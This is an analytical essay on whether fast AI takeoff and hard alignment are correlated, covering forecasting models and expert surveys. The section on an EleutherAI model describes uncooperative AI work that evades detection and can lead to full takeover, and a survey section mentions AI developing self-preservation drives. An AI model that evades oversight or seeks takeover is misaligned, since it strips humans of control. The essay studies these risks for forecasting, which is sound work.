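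Suppose the optimist learns that L is one standard deviation below its mean, because each gain in capability takes less research than expected. Alignment will get 100,000 person-years of labour instead of the 1 million in the optimist's middle estimate. If L and D are independent, the middle estimate of the labour alignment requires is still 100,000 person-years, so the chance of success is 50%. If they are not independent, the optimist should revise that estimate too.

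| Correlation | New middle estimate of the requirement | Chance of success before the news | Chance of success after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow–hard (ρ = 0.5) | about 32,000 person-years | 84% | 72% |
| None (ρ = 0) | 100,000 person-years | 76% | 50% |
| Fast–hard (ρ = −0.5) | about 316,000 person-years | 72% | 28% |

With a slow–hard correlation, a fast takeoff means less labour, but it also means that research has turned out to be productive, so alignment probably needs less of it. With a fast–hard correlation, there is less labour and the problem is probably harder. In both cases the forecaster is also slightly surer of the requirement, since its standard deviation falls from 1 to √(1 − ρ²), or about 0.87. The chance of success is therefore Φ(0.5/0.87), or 72%, with the slow–hard correlation and Φ(−0.5/0.87), or 28%, with the fast–hard one.

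Before the news, the forecaster averages over fast and slow takeoffs, and the correlation affects only how widely the gap between L and D varies. After the news, the correlation raises or lowers the expected requirement, depending on its sign. Two optimists who began with the same estimates of L and D go from 12 points apart to 44 points apart after hearing the same news.

The same applies in reverse to a pessimist who learns that takeoff will be slow. If L turns out to be one standard deviation above its mean, the chance of success rises from 24% to 50% with no correlation, and from 28% to 72% if fast takeoff tends to go with hard alignment. If slow takeoff tends to go with hard alignment, it rises only from 16% to 28%, because the extra labour is a sign that there is more work to do.

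If companies deliberately moved enough AI researchers to alignment to multiply the available labour by ten, the move would not be evidence about how hard the research is. The pessimist's chance of success would therefore rise to 50%, however strongly slow takeoff is correlated with hard alignment. So a pessimist who believes in that correlation should take little comfort from signs of a slow takeoff, but has the most to gain from a deliberate increase in alignment labour.

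The optimist's figures apply only to a takeoff that is fast because progress takes little work. If the takeoff is fast because AI researchers think quickly, Lifland's argument is no reason to revise the requirement.

### Where the model is too simple

The comparison between correlations keeps the middle estimates of L and D fixed, but the reasons for believing in a correlation may also change those estimates. Suppose a pessimist reads Byrnes and decides that a simple core is a serious possibility. The fast–hard correlation alone would raise their chance of success from 24% to 28%. But they should probably also expect less labour and a larger requirement. If that moved m from −1 to −1.5, their chance of success would be 19% even with the correlation, so they would end up more pessimistic than before.

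Normal distributions also make extreme outcomes too rare. For example, the model assigns no probability to alignment being impossible. If there is a 10% chance that no amount of labour would be enough, and the optimist's 84% applies only to the other 90%, the overall chance of success is about 76%. As ρ approaches 1 in the illustration, the optimist's chance of success approaches 100%, which is more confidence than any forecaster should have.

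A single correlation can't represent both Lifland's argument and Greenblatt's exception, because fast progress could be evidence of easier or harder alignment, depending on how fast it is. A takeoff somewhat faster than expected may only mean that research is productive, which would suggest that alignment is easier. If superintelligence arrived after 30 person-years of work, a simple core would be a much better explanation, and that would suggest that alignment is harder.

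The formula gives the optimist at least a 69% chance of success, whatever the value of ρ. But even if L and D each follow a bell curve, they could depend on each other in ways that ρ doesn't capture. Barbiero gives bounds for cases where the relationship between strength and load is unknown. With the optimist's figures, those bounds put the chance of success anywhere from 38% to 100%. It is lowest when the requirement is usually just above the labour available.

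Finally, the model treats alignment as a single test that depends on total labour. But Greenblatt's estimate has two stages, and an unexpectedly hard problem could cause trouble at both. In a fast takeoff, slow human checking could also make people miss the deadline, even if alignment needs only a third of the research they expected.

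## What published forecasting models assume

In the illustration with available labour and the labour requirement, two forecasters who disagreed only about the correlation ended up 44 percentage points apart after the same news about takeoff. You might expect to find that correlation in published models of AI risk, but few include both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. The most detailed takeoff models have no measure of alignment difficulty. One recent model includes such a measure, but in that model takeoff speed affects only the dates.

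### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the case for catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability. The first two are that building highly capable AI systems will be possible and affordable, and that people will have strong incentives to do it. The third is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The rest are that some misaligned systems will seek power, that their power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses control, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the overall risk.

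In Carlsmith's argument, alignment difficulty has its own premise, but takeoff speed doesn't. He says he focuses less than some writers on extremely rapid capability growth and on AI that improves itself. Speed still matters to the later premises, especially the one about losing control, because a slow takeoff gives people longer to notice and correct power-seeking.

A chain like this can give the right answer even if speed and difficulty are correlated, as long as the forecaster accounts for the correlation in the later probabilities. In the two-theory example, a fast takeoff was 50% likely overall but 60% likely if alignment is hard (36 out of 60). Suppose that, when alignment is hard, humanity loses control in 60% of fast takeoffs and 20% of slow ones. The chance of losing control if alignment is hard is then 44%. A forecaster who mistakenly used the overall 50% chance of a fast takeoff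 would get 40%.

Multiplying these probabilities by the 60% chance of hard alignment gives an overall risk of about 26% or 24%. The difference is small, but readers who see only the final probabilities can't tell which calculation the forecaster did.

### Davidson's distance and speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats the duration of takeoff as roughly a distance divided by an average speed. The distance is how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can perform only 20% of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

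There is little evidence about the size of this gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggest a gap of only about two orders of magnitude. If partly automating a job is nearly as hard as automating all of it, the gap could be smaller still.

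To estimate takeoff speed, Davidson first considers human investment alone. Companies buy more chips, the chips improve, and researchers find better algorithms. Together these raise the effective compute in the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. A more careful calculation that includes bottlenecks gives 12 years. Davidson then assumes that AI takes over some of the research and some of the wider economy, which cuts the time to about five years.

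He also runs the model on many sets of inputs using a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents 10,000 such runs and lets visitors enter their own values. Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. One in ten lasts less than 0.8 years, and one in ten lasts more than 12.5.

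Davidson's own estimate has almost the same median as the model's, three years, but a wider spread. He gives a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years. He allows for delays that the model leaves out, and for a sudden jump in capability, which the model can't produce because it assumes continuous progress. He puts the chance of a substantial jump around human level at about 6%.

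### Inputs that move together

Davidson draws the inputs from correlated distributions. If spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research usually does too. Investment also tends to grow faster when the training requirement for AGI is low, because it starts from a lower base. A high training requirement tends to come with a wide gap between the training needed for AGI and the training needed for the easiest 20% of tasks. For example, if the hardest tasks need an especially demanding kind of training, AI may be able to do the easiest 20% with far less.

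These correlations make very short and very long takeoffs more common. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be two or six orders of magnitude, and AI is equally likely to cross 0.5 or 1.5 orders a year. If the two are independent, takeoff lasts 16 months a quarter of the time, four years half the time and 12 years a quarter of the time. If a small gap always comes with fast progress, takeoff lasts 16 months half the time and 12 years the other half. Davidson thinks he probably made his correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the probability of both extremes.

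Some of the dependence comes from checking the simulation's draws against what AI can do now. A low training requirement with a wide gap would mean that AI could already do a substantial share of human work. When a run implies that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the simulation keeps the training requirement and redraws the other inputs. This lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The check would make the requirement and the gap correlated even for a forecaster who began with no view about how they are related.

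Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland and others, applied the same reasoning when he tried the model. He assumed a training requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ operations, far below Davidson's 10³⁶. He suggested also reducing the gap from 10,000 to 100, because a smaller requirement probably means a smaller gap. With the original gap, AI would have been able to do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run only about ten times the size of the largest at the time.

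A model can also make inputs depend on each other without anyone specifying a correlation. One critic of Davidson's model found in its code that it calculates the requirement for every level of automation from two numbers, the requirement for full automation and the gap. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged. The code then lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks. As a result, AI automates 6% of tasks about two and a half years sooner, and Davidson assumes that investors recognize AI's potential at that level of automation.

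The same critic disputed one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. Christiano makes a similar argument. In the model, widening the gap alone has this effect. But whatever makes the gap wide might also make AI labour a poor substitute for human researchers. When the critic made both changes and removed the option of running a smaller model for longer, takeoff was slower and AGI came later.

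### The difficulty in Davidson's model

Davidson reports a strong relationship between takeoff speed and the difficulty of building AGI, not the difficulty of aligning it. Easier AGI goes with faster takeoff for two reasons. If AGI is easy to build, the gap can't be very wide. Companies also start crossing the gap while their largest training runs still use a small share of the world's chips, so they can cross much of it just by using more chips.

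This resembles Lifland's argument that alignment is easier when takeoff is fast, but doesn't establish it. Davidson measures the difficulty of AGI mainly in computing power, whereas Lifland is concerned with how much each hour of research achieves. AGI could need a thousand times more compute than expected without alignment needing any more research.

Davidson's model doesn't include alignment. He writes that it can't directly predict events such as unaligned AI killing everyone, though he thinks these are plausibly correlated with things it can predict. In his strongest case for a fast takeoff, he adds that the period that matters for safety may be shorter than the one he measures. AI that could give clear warning of alignment problems probably arrives after AI that can do 20% of tasks, and AI that could kill everyone probably arrives before AI that can do all of them. The model's median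 is about three years, so there could be much less than three years to learn from a warning and act on it.

### The AI Futures model

Compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his model's median date for AGI moves from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The newer model focuses more on what happens once AI automates AI research.

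The model has three stages. The first extrapolates the length of coding tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, to the point where AI can do all of an AI company's coding. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research, and the model estimates how long it takes to reach superintelligence. In some simulations this takes months. In others, progress stalls, and AI reaches superintelligence only after more computing power becomes available.

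The fastest takeoffs usually need a feedback loop in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of the research speed-up take less time than the last. Whether this loop occurs depends on how much better the top researchers are than typical ones, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's middle estimates, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so better taste alone doesn't produce the loop. But the doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*.

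Timelines and takeoff speed aren't independent in this model either. Among simulations in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a stronger feedback loop than the earlier model did, roughly twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because some inputs determine how much automation helps both before and after that milestone, and partly because the AI Futures Project deliberately correlated how quickly AI improves at coding with how quickly it improves at research taste.

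Kokotajlo isn't sure this correlation has the right sign. If AGI takes a long time to arrive, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power. The first methods to reach it may also use compute inefficiently, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A late arrival could therefore make takeoff extremely fast. The model makes the dependence explicit, so he and Lifland can disagree with its output in this way.

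They can't do the same for alignment, because the model predicts capabilities and has no labour requirement for alignment. Lifland's argument for a slow–hard correlation would be fairly easy to add. Takeoff tends to be slow in simulations where good ideas quickly become harder to find, and a modeller could also raise the labour requirement for alignment in those simulations. Byrnes's simple core would be harder to add, because the model extrapolates from existing AI systems and he expects a different kind of AI. A modeller who added only the arguments that were easy to add would therefore get a slow–hard correlation, regardless of which arguments were stronger.

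### When speed is only a clock

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model in 2026 that includes alignment difficulty. It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into cooperative work, which tends to make later systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which tends to make them harder to oversee and correct. It represents alignment difficulty as an input called "leakage", the rate at which people and cooperative AI produce uncooperative work by accident. The main output is the share of AI labour that ends up uncooperative.

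The amount of new uncooperative work is

(1 − f) × (k × c + j × h + r × u).

Here c and u are the cooperative and uncooperative shares of AI labour, and h is the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. The leakage rates are k for AI and j for people. How well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work is r, and f is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers can already find and fix. Some uncooperative work goes into evading detection, which gradually lowers f.

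In EleutherAI's central case, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative at the start, both leakage rates are about 6%, and r is 1. The uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. Halving the AI leakage rate would keep the share below 10%. These inputs are very uncertain. EleutherAI estimates leakage from current rates of misbehaviour and assumes that AI and people have the same rate.

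Takeoff speed doesn't affect the level at which the uncooperative share settles, because the model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in months. If AI labour doubles every five months, it overtakes human labour after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after that. If AI labour doubles twice as fast, both happen in half the time, and the share still settles at 25%.

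But this requires developers to fix problems faster whenever AI progress speeds up. EleutherAI bases its rate of fixing on Anthropic's tests, in which scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months. AI labour doubles about every five months, so the ratio of fixing to growth is about 1.3. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months but the scores still took four months to halve, the ratio would be about 0.6. EleutherAI finds that a ratio below its central value leads to full takeover by uncooperative AI. The outcome is therefore independent of takeoff speed only if no part of the fixing has to happen at a human pace.

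Leakage also stays constant as AI becomes more capable. EleutherAI acknowledges that it would rise if alignment became harder, for instance because more autonomous systems pursue broader goals that conflict more often with safety rules. To represent the adversarial AI in *AI 2027*, EleutherAI raises leakage suddenly to 90%. Even a thirtyfold increase in both fixing and monitoring then leaves the uncooperative share at just over 10%. The sudden rise is close to what Soares fears from a sharp left turn, but EleutherAI assumes it, so the model can't show that jumps in capability cause such rises.

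About 35% of EleutherAI's simulated futures end well. Giving the simulations with higher leakage a shorter doubling time would correlate fast takeoff with hard alignment, but it wouldn't change that figure, because the doubling time affects only the dates. Fewer of the fast takeoffs would end well, and more of the slow ones, so a forecaster who saw a fast takeoff should consider a good outcome less likely.

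EleutherAI suggests watching observed misbehaviour instead of takeoff speed. If misbehaviour is no higher than today's level when AI labour overtakes human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. These figures depend on EleutherAI's assumptions, but they illustrate how evidence about alignment can be useful without also being evidence about takeoff.

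### Comparing the models

Martin, who devised the ten levels of alignment difficulty, has also compared strategies for governing AI across different timelines and levels of difficulty. Martin says takeoff speed correlates with both, but links it only to timelines, reasoning that if AGI is further away, AI has to progress more gradually from where it is now. Kokotajlo doubts this inference. Martin links alignment difficulty instead to the balance between attack and defence, arguing that AI that is hard to align is also hard to use for defence. Martin gives no separate reason for speed and difficulty to be correlated.

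| Model | Takeoff speed | Alignment difficulty | Dependence between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | No separate premise | One premise in the chain | Each probability assumes the earlier premises |
| Davidson | Main output | Absent | Correlated draws, plus a check against present AI |
| AI Futures Project | Main output | Absent | Coding and research taste tend to improve together |
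| EleutherAI | Changes dates but not the outcome | Input, constant over time | Same leakage rate for people and AI in the central case |
| Martin's comparison of strategies | Secondary variable | One of two main variables | Speed linked to timelines, difficulty to attack and defence |

None of these models treats both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty as uncertain and also lets knowing one change the estimate of the other. Greenblatt's estimate doesn't either.

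The takeoff models are not evidence that speed and difficulty are independent. Davidson and the AI Futures Project were asking a different question and didn't test for a correlation. A forecaster who multiplies the chance of a fast takeoff from one of their models by a separate estimate of alignment difficulty is adding the assumption of independence.

### What the random draws represent

A simulation of Davidson's model draws every uncertain input at random, even though the inputs are uncertain for different reasons. The growth of investment depends on decisions that companies haven't made yet. The compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms is closer to a fixed quantity that nobody has worked out yet.

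Much of the spread in simulated takeoff times comes from not knowing constants, and learning one of them could move the whole distribution. So although one run in ten has a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years, it doesn't follow that one takeoff in ten would be that short if history repeated itself. When Davidson reran the simulation with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, the 90th percentile fell from 12.5 years to 6.1, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

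Mixing ignorance and chance does no harm in a single overall forecast. The distinction matters more to someone choosing a policy, who can slow investment but can't change how much compute a given algorithm needs. It also matters when the uncertain inputs are themselves probabilities, as they would be in a simulation of a chain like Carlsmith's.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a fast takeoff is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, depending on some unknown fact about intelligence, and thinks the same about the chance of hard alignment. The overall chance of each is then 50%. If a simulation draws the two values independently, the average chance of both a fast takeoff and hard alignment is 25%. If one fact makes both values high or both low, the average is 41%. If it always makes one high and the other low, the average is 9%. Running the simulation more times would make the average more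 precise but provide no evidence about which assumption is right.

With independent draws, the chance of both is 9% or less in three-quarters of the runs and 81% in the rest. The forecaster doesn't know which run resembles the real world, so their own probability is the average across runs, 25%. The median run understates this probability because it doesn't reflect the runs at 81%.

A modeller who doesn't know how takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are related may leave the correlation at zero because that seems neutral. Zero might be right if Lifland's shared returns to research and Byrnes's simple core roughly cancel out. Even then, speed and difficulty wouldn't be independent if moderately fast and extremely fast takeoffs were evidence for opposite conclusions about alignment.

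A model could handle this by first sampling a theory of intelligence, then sampling takeoff speed and alignment difficulty from the probabilities that theory implies. In the two-theory example, this would give the correct 36% chance of both fast takeoff and hard alignment without anyone having to choose a correlation. Readers who disagreed could change the credence in each theory, or the probabilities it implies, and see how much the result changed.

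## What surveys show about which beliefs go together

The published models leave forecasters to decide how takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are related. A survey could show whether those who expect a fast takeoff also expect alignment to be hard.

If survey respondents who expect fast takeoff also tend to expect alignment to be hard, there are several possible reasons. They might share a sound theory of intelligence that implies both beliefs, or they might have picked up both from the same few writers. The survey might have attracted people with particular combinations of views. Or some respondents might be pessimistic about AI in general. Whatever the reason, the correlation wouldn't show that fast takeoff and hard alignment go together in the world.

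### Across people and within one person

Suppose an optimist gives a 20% chance to fast takeoff and a 20% chance to alignment being hard, and a pessimist gives 80% to each. Both people consider takeoff speed and alignment difficulty independent. A survey of people like these would find a perfect correlation between expecting fast takeoff and expecting alignment to be hard, even though none of them thinks one is evidence of the other.

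The correlation across respondents can even have the opposite sign from the one each respondent believes exists. For example, everyone could agree with Lifland that slow takeoff and hard alignment tend to go together, while pessimists give higher probabilities than optimists to both fast takeoff and hard alignment. The survey would then appear to support a correlation between fast takeoff and hard alignment.

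Someone who trusts the optimist and the pessimist equally has a reason to link fast takeoff with hard alignment. The average of their forecasts is 50% for fast takeoff, 50% for hard alignment and 34% for both, which is more than the 25% expected if they were independent. A fast takeoff would suggest that the pessimist understands AI better, so the chance of hard alignment would rise to 68%. But this makes sense only if the pessimist's two beliefs come from the same understanding of AI. If they come from general gloominess, being right about takeoff doesn't make the pessimist much more likely to be right about alignment.

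Comparing people's best guesses also leaves out much of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from individual experts' own uncertainty.

### The general factor of doom

In a 2022 essay for AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, Jeffrey Heninger suggested that many people answer questions about AI based on a "general factor of doom", an overall sense of how bad things are. He got the idea from a survey of climate experts by Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger. Experts who expected severe damage from climate change, and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it, were more opposed to geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. Heninger thought this was backwards,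 because people who expect the present approach to fail should be more willing to consider another. He guessed that each expert's overall sense of doom had shaped all their answers.

Readers of the essay offered other explanations. Experts may see geoengineering as a rival to cutting emissions, or fear that it will give governments an excuse not to cut them. One reader quoted the climate study's suggestion that support for geoengineering would grow as more experts saw or expected damage in their own countries. General pessimism doesn't explain that very well, since expecting damage at home is itself pessimistic.

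For AI, Heninger listed nine questions:

- how soon powerful AGI will arrive
- how fast takeoff will be
- how fragile human values are
- how hard it is to teach an AI a system of values
- how hard it is to make an AI that accepts correction
- whether simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones
- how likely extinction is if nobody solves alignment
- how hard it is to design good rules for AI research
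- how hard it is to enforce them

He had a vague impression, but no good evidence, that many people's answers were correlated. He accepted that some pairs of answers should be correlated, but would be surprised if all of them were. During the pandemic he had been too pessimistic about vaccines, which took only two days to design, and too optimistic about public health agencies. He expected AI to be similarly mixed.

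Heninger then checked three pairs of answers from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers:

| First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that technological progress is ten times faster two years after human-level AI | Year by which human-level AI is 50% likely |
| Chance of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI | Chance of human-level AI within 20 years |
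| Chance of extinction because people lose control of AI | Chance of human-level AI within 10 years |

None of the pairs looked correlated to Heninger, though he gave no figures. The first two pairs compare timelines with takeoff speed, and the third compares timelines with risk. He had answers about both takeoff speed and risk but never compared them, so his checks don't directly address whether people link fast takeoff with hard alignment.

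He thought the survey was probably irrelevant to his own question too, because he was curious about AI safety researchers and most of the respondents weren't safety researchers. He also couldn't tell whether the lack of correlation meant that respondents had several detailed models of AI or none at all.

Heninger recommended answering each question independently, combining the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimating the overall risk. This would help keep general pessimism from influencing every answer. But taken literally, it would also remove correlations that people have good reasons to believe in, such as the one in the two-theory example.

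### Which beliefs should go together

Kokotajlo replied that timelines, takeoff speed and the risk of catastrophe should be heavily correlated, and he was surprised that people's views on them weren't more correlated. He linked timelines to takeoff speed through how hard AGI is to build, as Davidson's model does. Short timelines and a fast takeoff both leave less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes, so both raise the risk.

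These are good reasons, but the ones linking speed to risk are about deadlines, which affect only practical difficulty. A survey could therefore find a strong correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and expecting catastrophe even if its respondents see no connection between speed and intrinsic difficulty.

Another commenter suggested a belief that would connect them. Some people think AGI is an "attractor state", which researchers will fall into by default with little warning. That makes a fast takeoff and hard alignment both seem likely, much as the theory of one core insight does. But the commenter pointed out that pessimists also tend to hold beliefs that it doesn't explain:

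- smaller AI disasters won't change how anyone behaves
- someone will put vast resources into AGI even if others try seriously to prevent it
- narrow AI hardly matters strategically
- computing power will keep getting cheaper at about the present rate

Kokotajlo basically agreed that these four beliefs should be only mildly correlated with timelines and takeoff speed. He suggested measuring the actual correlations to find out how much general pessimism affects people's answers. This test would be useful but not conclusive because, as the commenter noted, someone who thinks *everything* is hard to align, including institutions and civilisations, would have a reason to hold several of these beliefs at once.

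General optimism can also influence people's views on both takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues that most machine-learning researchers implicitly assume that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change without overwhelming evidence, rather than confidently believing that AGI will go well. People who answered survey questions with that assumption would tend to expect both a slow takeoff and easy alignment, which would add to the correlation between the two beliefs as much as general pessimism does.

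### Separate answers from the same people

Surveys have covered speed and danger together for more than a decade. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when they expected high-level machine intelligence, how fast they thought it would develop and what risks they saw. Since then, researchers have usually published only the totals for each question, which don't show how each respondent's answers were combined.

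AI Impacts runs the largest surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which collected predictions from 2,778 researchers. Asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5%.

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covers 1,580 researchers, and about 10% of those invited replied. The median risk estimate doubled to 10%, and the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. Both medians moved in the direction pessimists would expect, but different respondents could be behind each shift.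 Portfolio gives no figure for how the two answers are related, and neither measures takeoff speed or alignment difficulty.

A 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) came closer to measuring beliefs about takeoff speed. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* says that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. More than half put the risk of losing control of AI, possibly catastrophically, at or above the level they considered acceptable. These figures don't show whether the people who expected superintelligence to follow quickly were also the ones worried about losing control. IST promised respondents confidentiality and reports only aggregated data, as its *AI and the Future of National Security* explains.

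Totals for each belief don't show how many people hold both. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Based on the percentages in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 48% thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help or would be able to within two years. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that such AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. The share who believed both could be from 11% to 48%, and would be about 30% if the two beliefs were unrelated.

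One recent survey gives a correlation between timelines and risk, though not between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in existential-risk work surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. The correlation between the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely and their estimate of existential risk was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. With so few respondents, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to zero. Their dates also all fell between 2027 and 2045, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

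Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, about how much they agreed with nine statements, and found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought others were overstating catastrophic risks also tended to think that future AI will be a tool without its own goals, and that we can always turn it off. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. None of the nine statements was about takeoff speed. The closest, that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, concerns timelines.

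Some of this clustering probably comes from mixing professions. AI safety researchers were about 9% of the sample. On a five-point agreement scale, they averaged 1.57 for "risks are overstated" and 1.29 for "we can always turn it off", while academics averaged 3.27 and 2.93. If everyone else had answered like the academics, this difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the two statements, even if the answers were unrelated within each profession. Field reported links only where the correlation was at least 0.25, so the mix of professions doesn't explain all of the clustering.

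### Who answers, and what they have read

People also choose whether to take part. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave an average risk estimate of 50.5% before the event began. The AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%.

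Who replies to a survey can create a correlation between beliefs as well as shift the average answer. Suppose 100 researchers divide evenly among the four combinations of fast or slow takeoff and hard or easy alignment. If the 25 who expect a slow takeoff and easy alignment don't reply and everyone else does, everyone left who expects a slow takeoff also expects hard alignment, compared with half of those who expect a fast one. The responses would show a correlation between slow takeoff and hard alignment that doesn't exist among the 100 researchers. If only the most worried (fast takeoff, hard alignment) and the least worried (slow takeoff, easy alignment) replied, the responses would instead show a perfect correlation between fast takeoff and hard alignment.

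*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project that deliberately recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

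Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that might lead to human extinction. The group that expected AI to become dominant sooner was also more worried about its goals, which is quite close to a pattern where people who expect a fast takeoff also expect alignment to be hard.

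It is still weak evidence that people in general connect the two. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed about the overall risk, so the groups were likely to disagree about anything that contributes to it. The date when AI becomes dominant depends on how much power people give it as well as on takeoff speed.

General pessimism doesn't fit the results very well, though. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues found a more specific difference, in that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly.

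People's views also depend on what they read and whom they trust. Someone persuaded by the evolution analogy could get both beliefs from it, and if many people were persuaded by the same essay, their views wouldn't be independent evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative things either group could learn was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers thought participants were more likely to take such a change as a sign of surprising new information than to simply defer to their peers.

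*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes an extreme case of shared sources. Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Kauk says their answers aren't independent judgements and probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts.

### Asking about fast and slow takeoff separately

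A better survey would ask each person how likely alignment is to be hard if takeoff is fast, and how likely if it is slow. A person's general mood should affect both answers, so the difference between the two answers is a better measure of whether that person thinks speed is evidence about difficulty. The last two rows below use the two-theory example and its reverse.

| Respondent | Chance of fast takeoff | Chance of hard alignment if fast | Chance of hard alignment if slow |
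|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist who sees no link | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pessimist who sees no link | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Believer in a fast–hard correlation | 50% | 72% | 48% |
| Believer in a slow–hard correlation | 50% | 48% | 72% |

The Forecasting Research Institute has already used a similar design in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which gives results from the institute's expert panel in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

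General pessimism is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between two scenarios. But the scenarios describe how advanced AI is by 2030, which mixes timelines with takeoff speed, and the catastrophe could come from misuse as easily as from misalignment. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. This is Kokotajlo's point about deadlines, so the panel's answers don't show whether experts think a fast takeoff makes alignment intrinsically harder.

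Conditional questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, could help show whether beliefs about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty go together. Forecasters there already estimate the time between weaker general AI and superintelligence, but there doesn't appear to be a published forecast of how hard alignment would be if that time were short or long. Such a forecast would also need an agreed way to judge afterwards whether alignment had been hard.

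A new survey would therefore need careful wording. It could define hard alignment as needing more than a million person-years of research, however much time there is, and ask separately whether developers would finish in time. It would also have to specify why takeoff is fast or slow, because a slow takeoff imposed by governments is no evidence about alignment's intrinsic difficulty.

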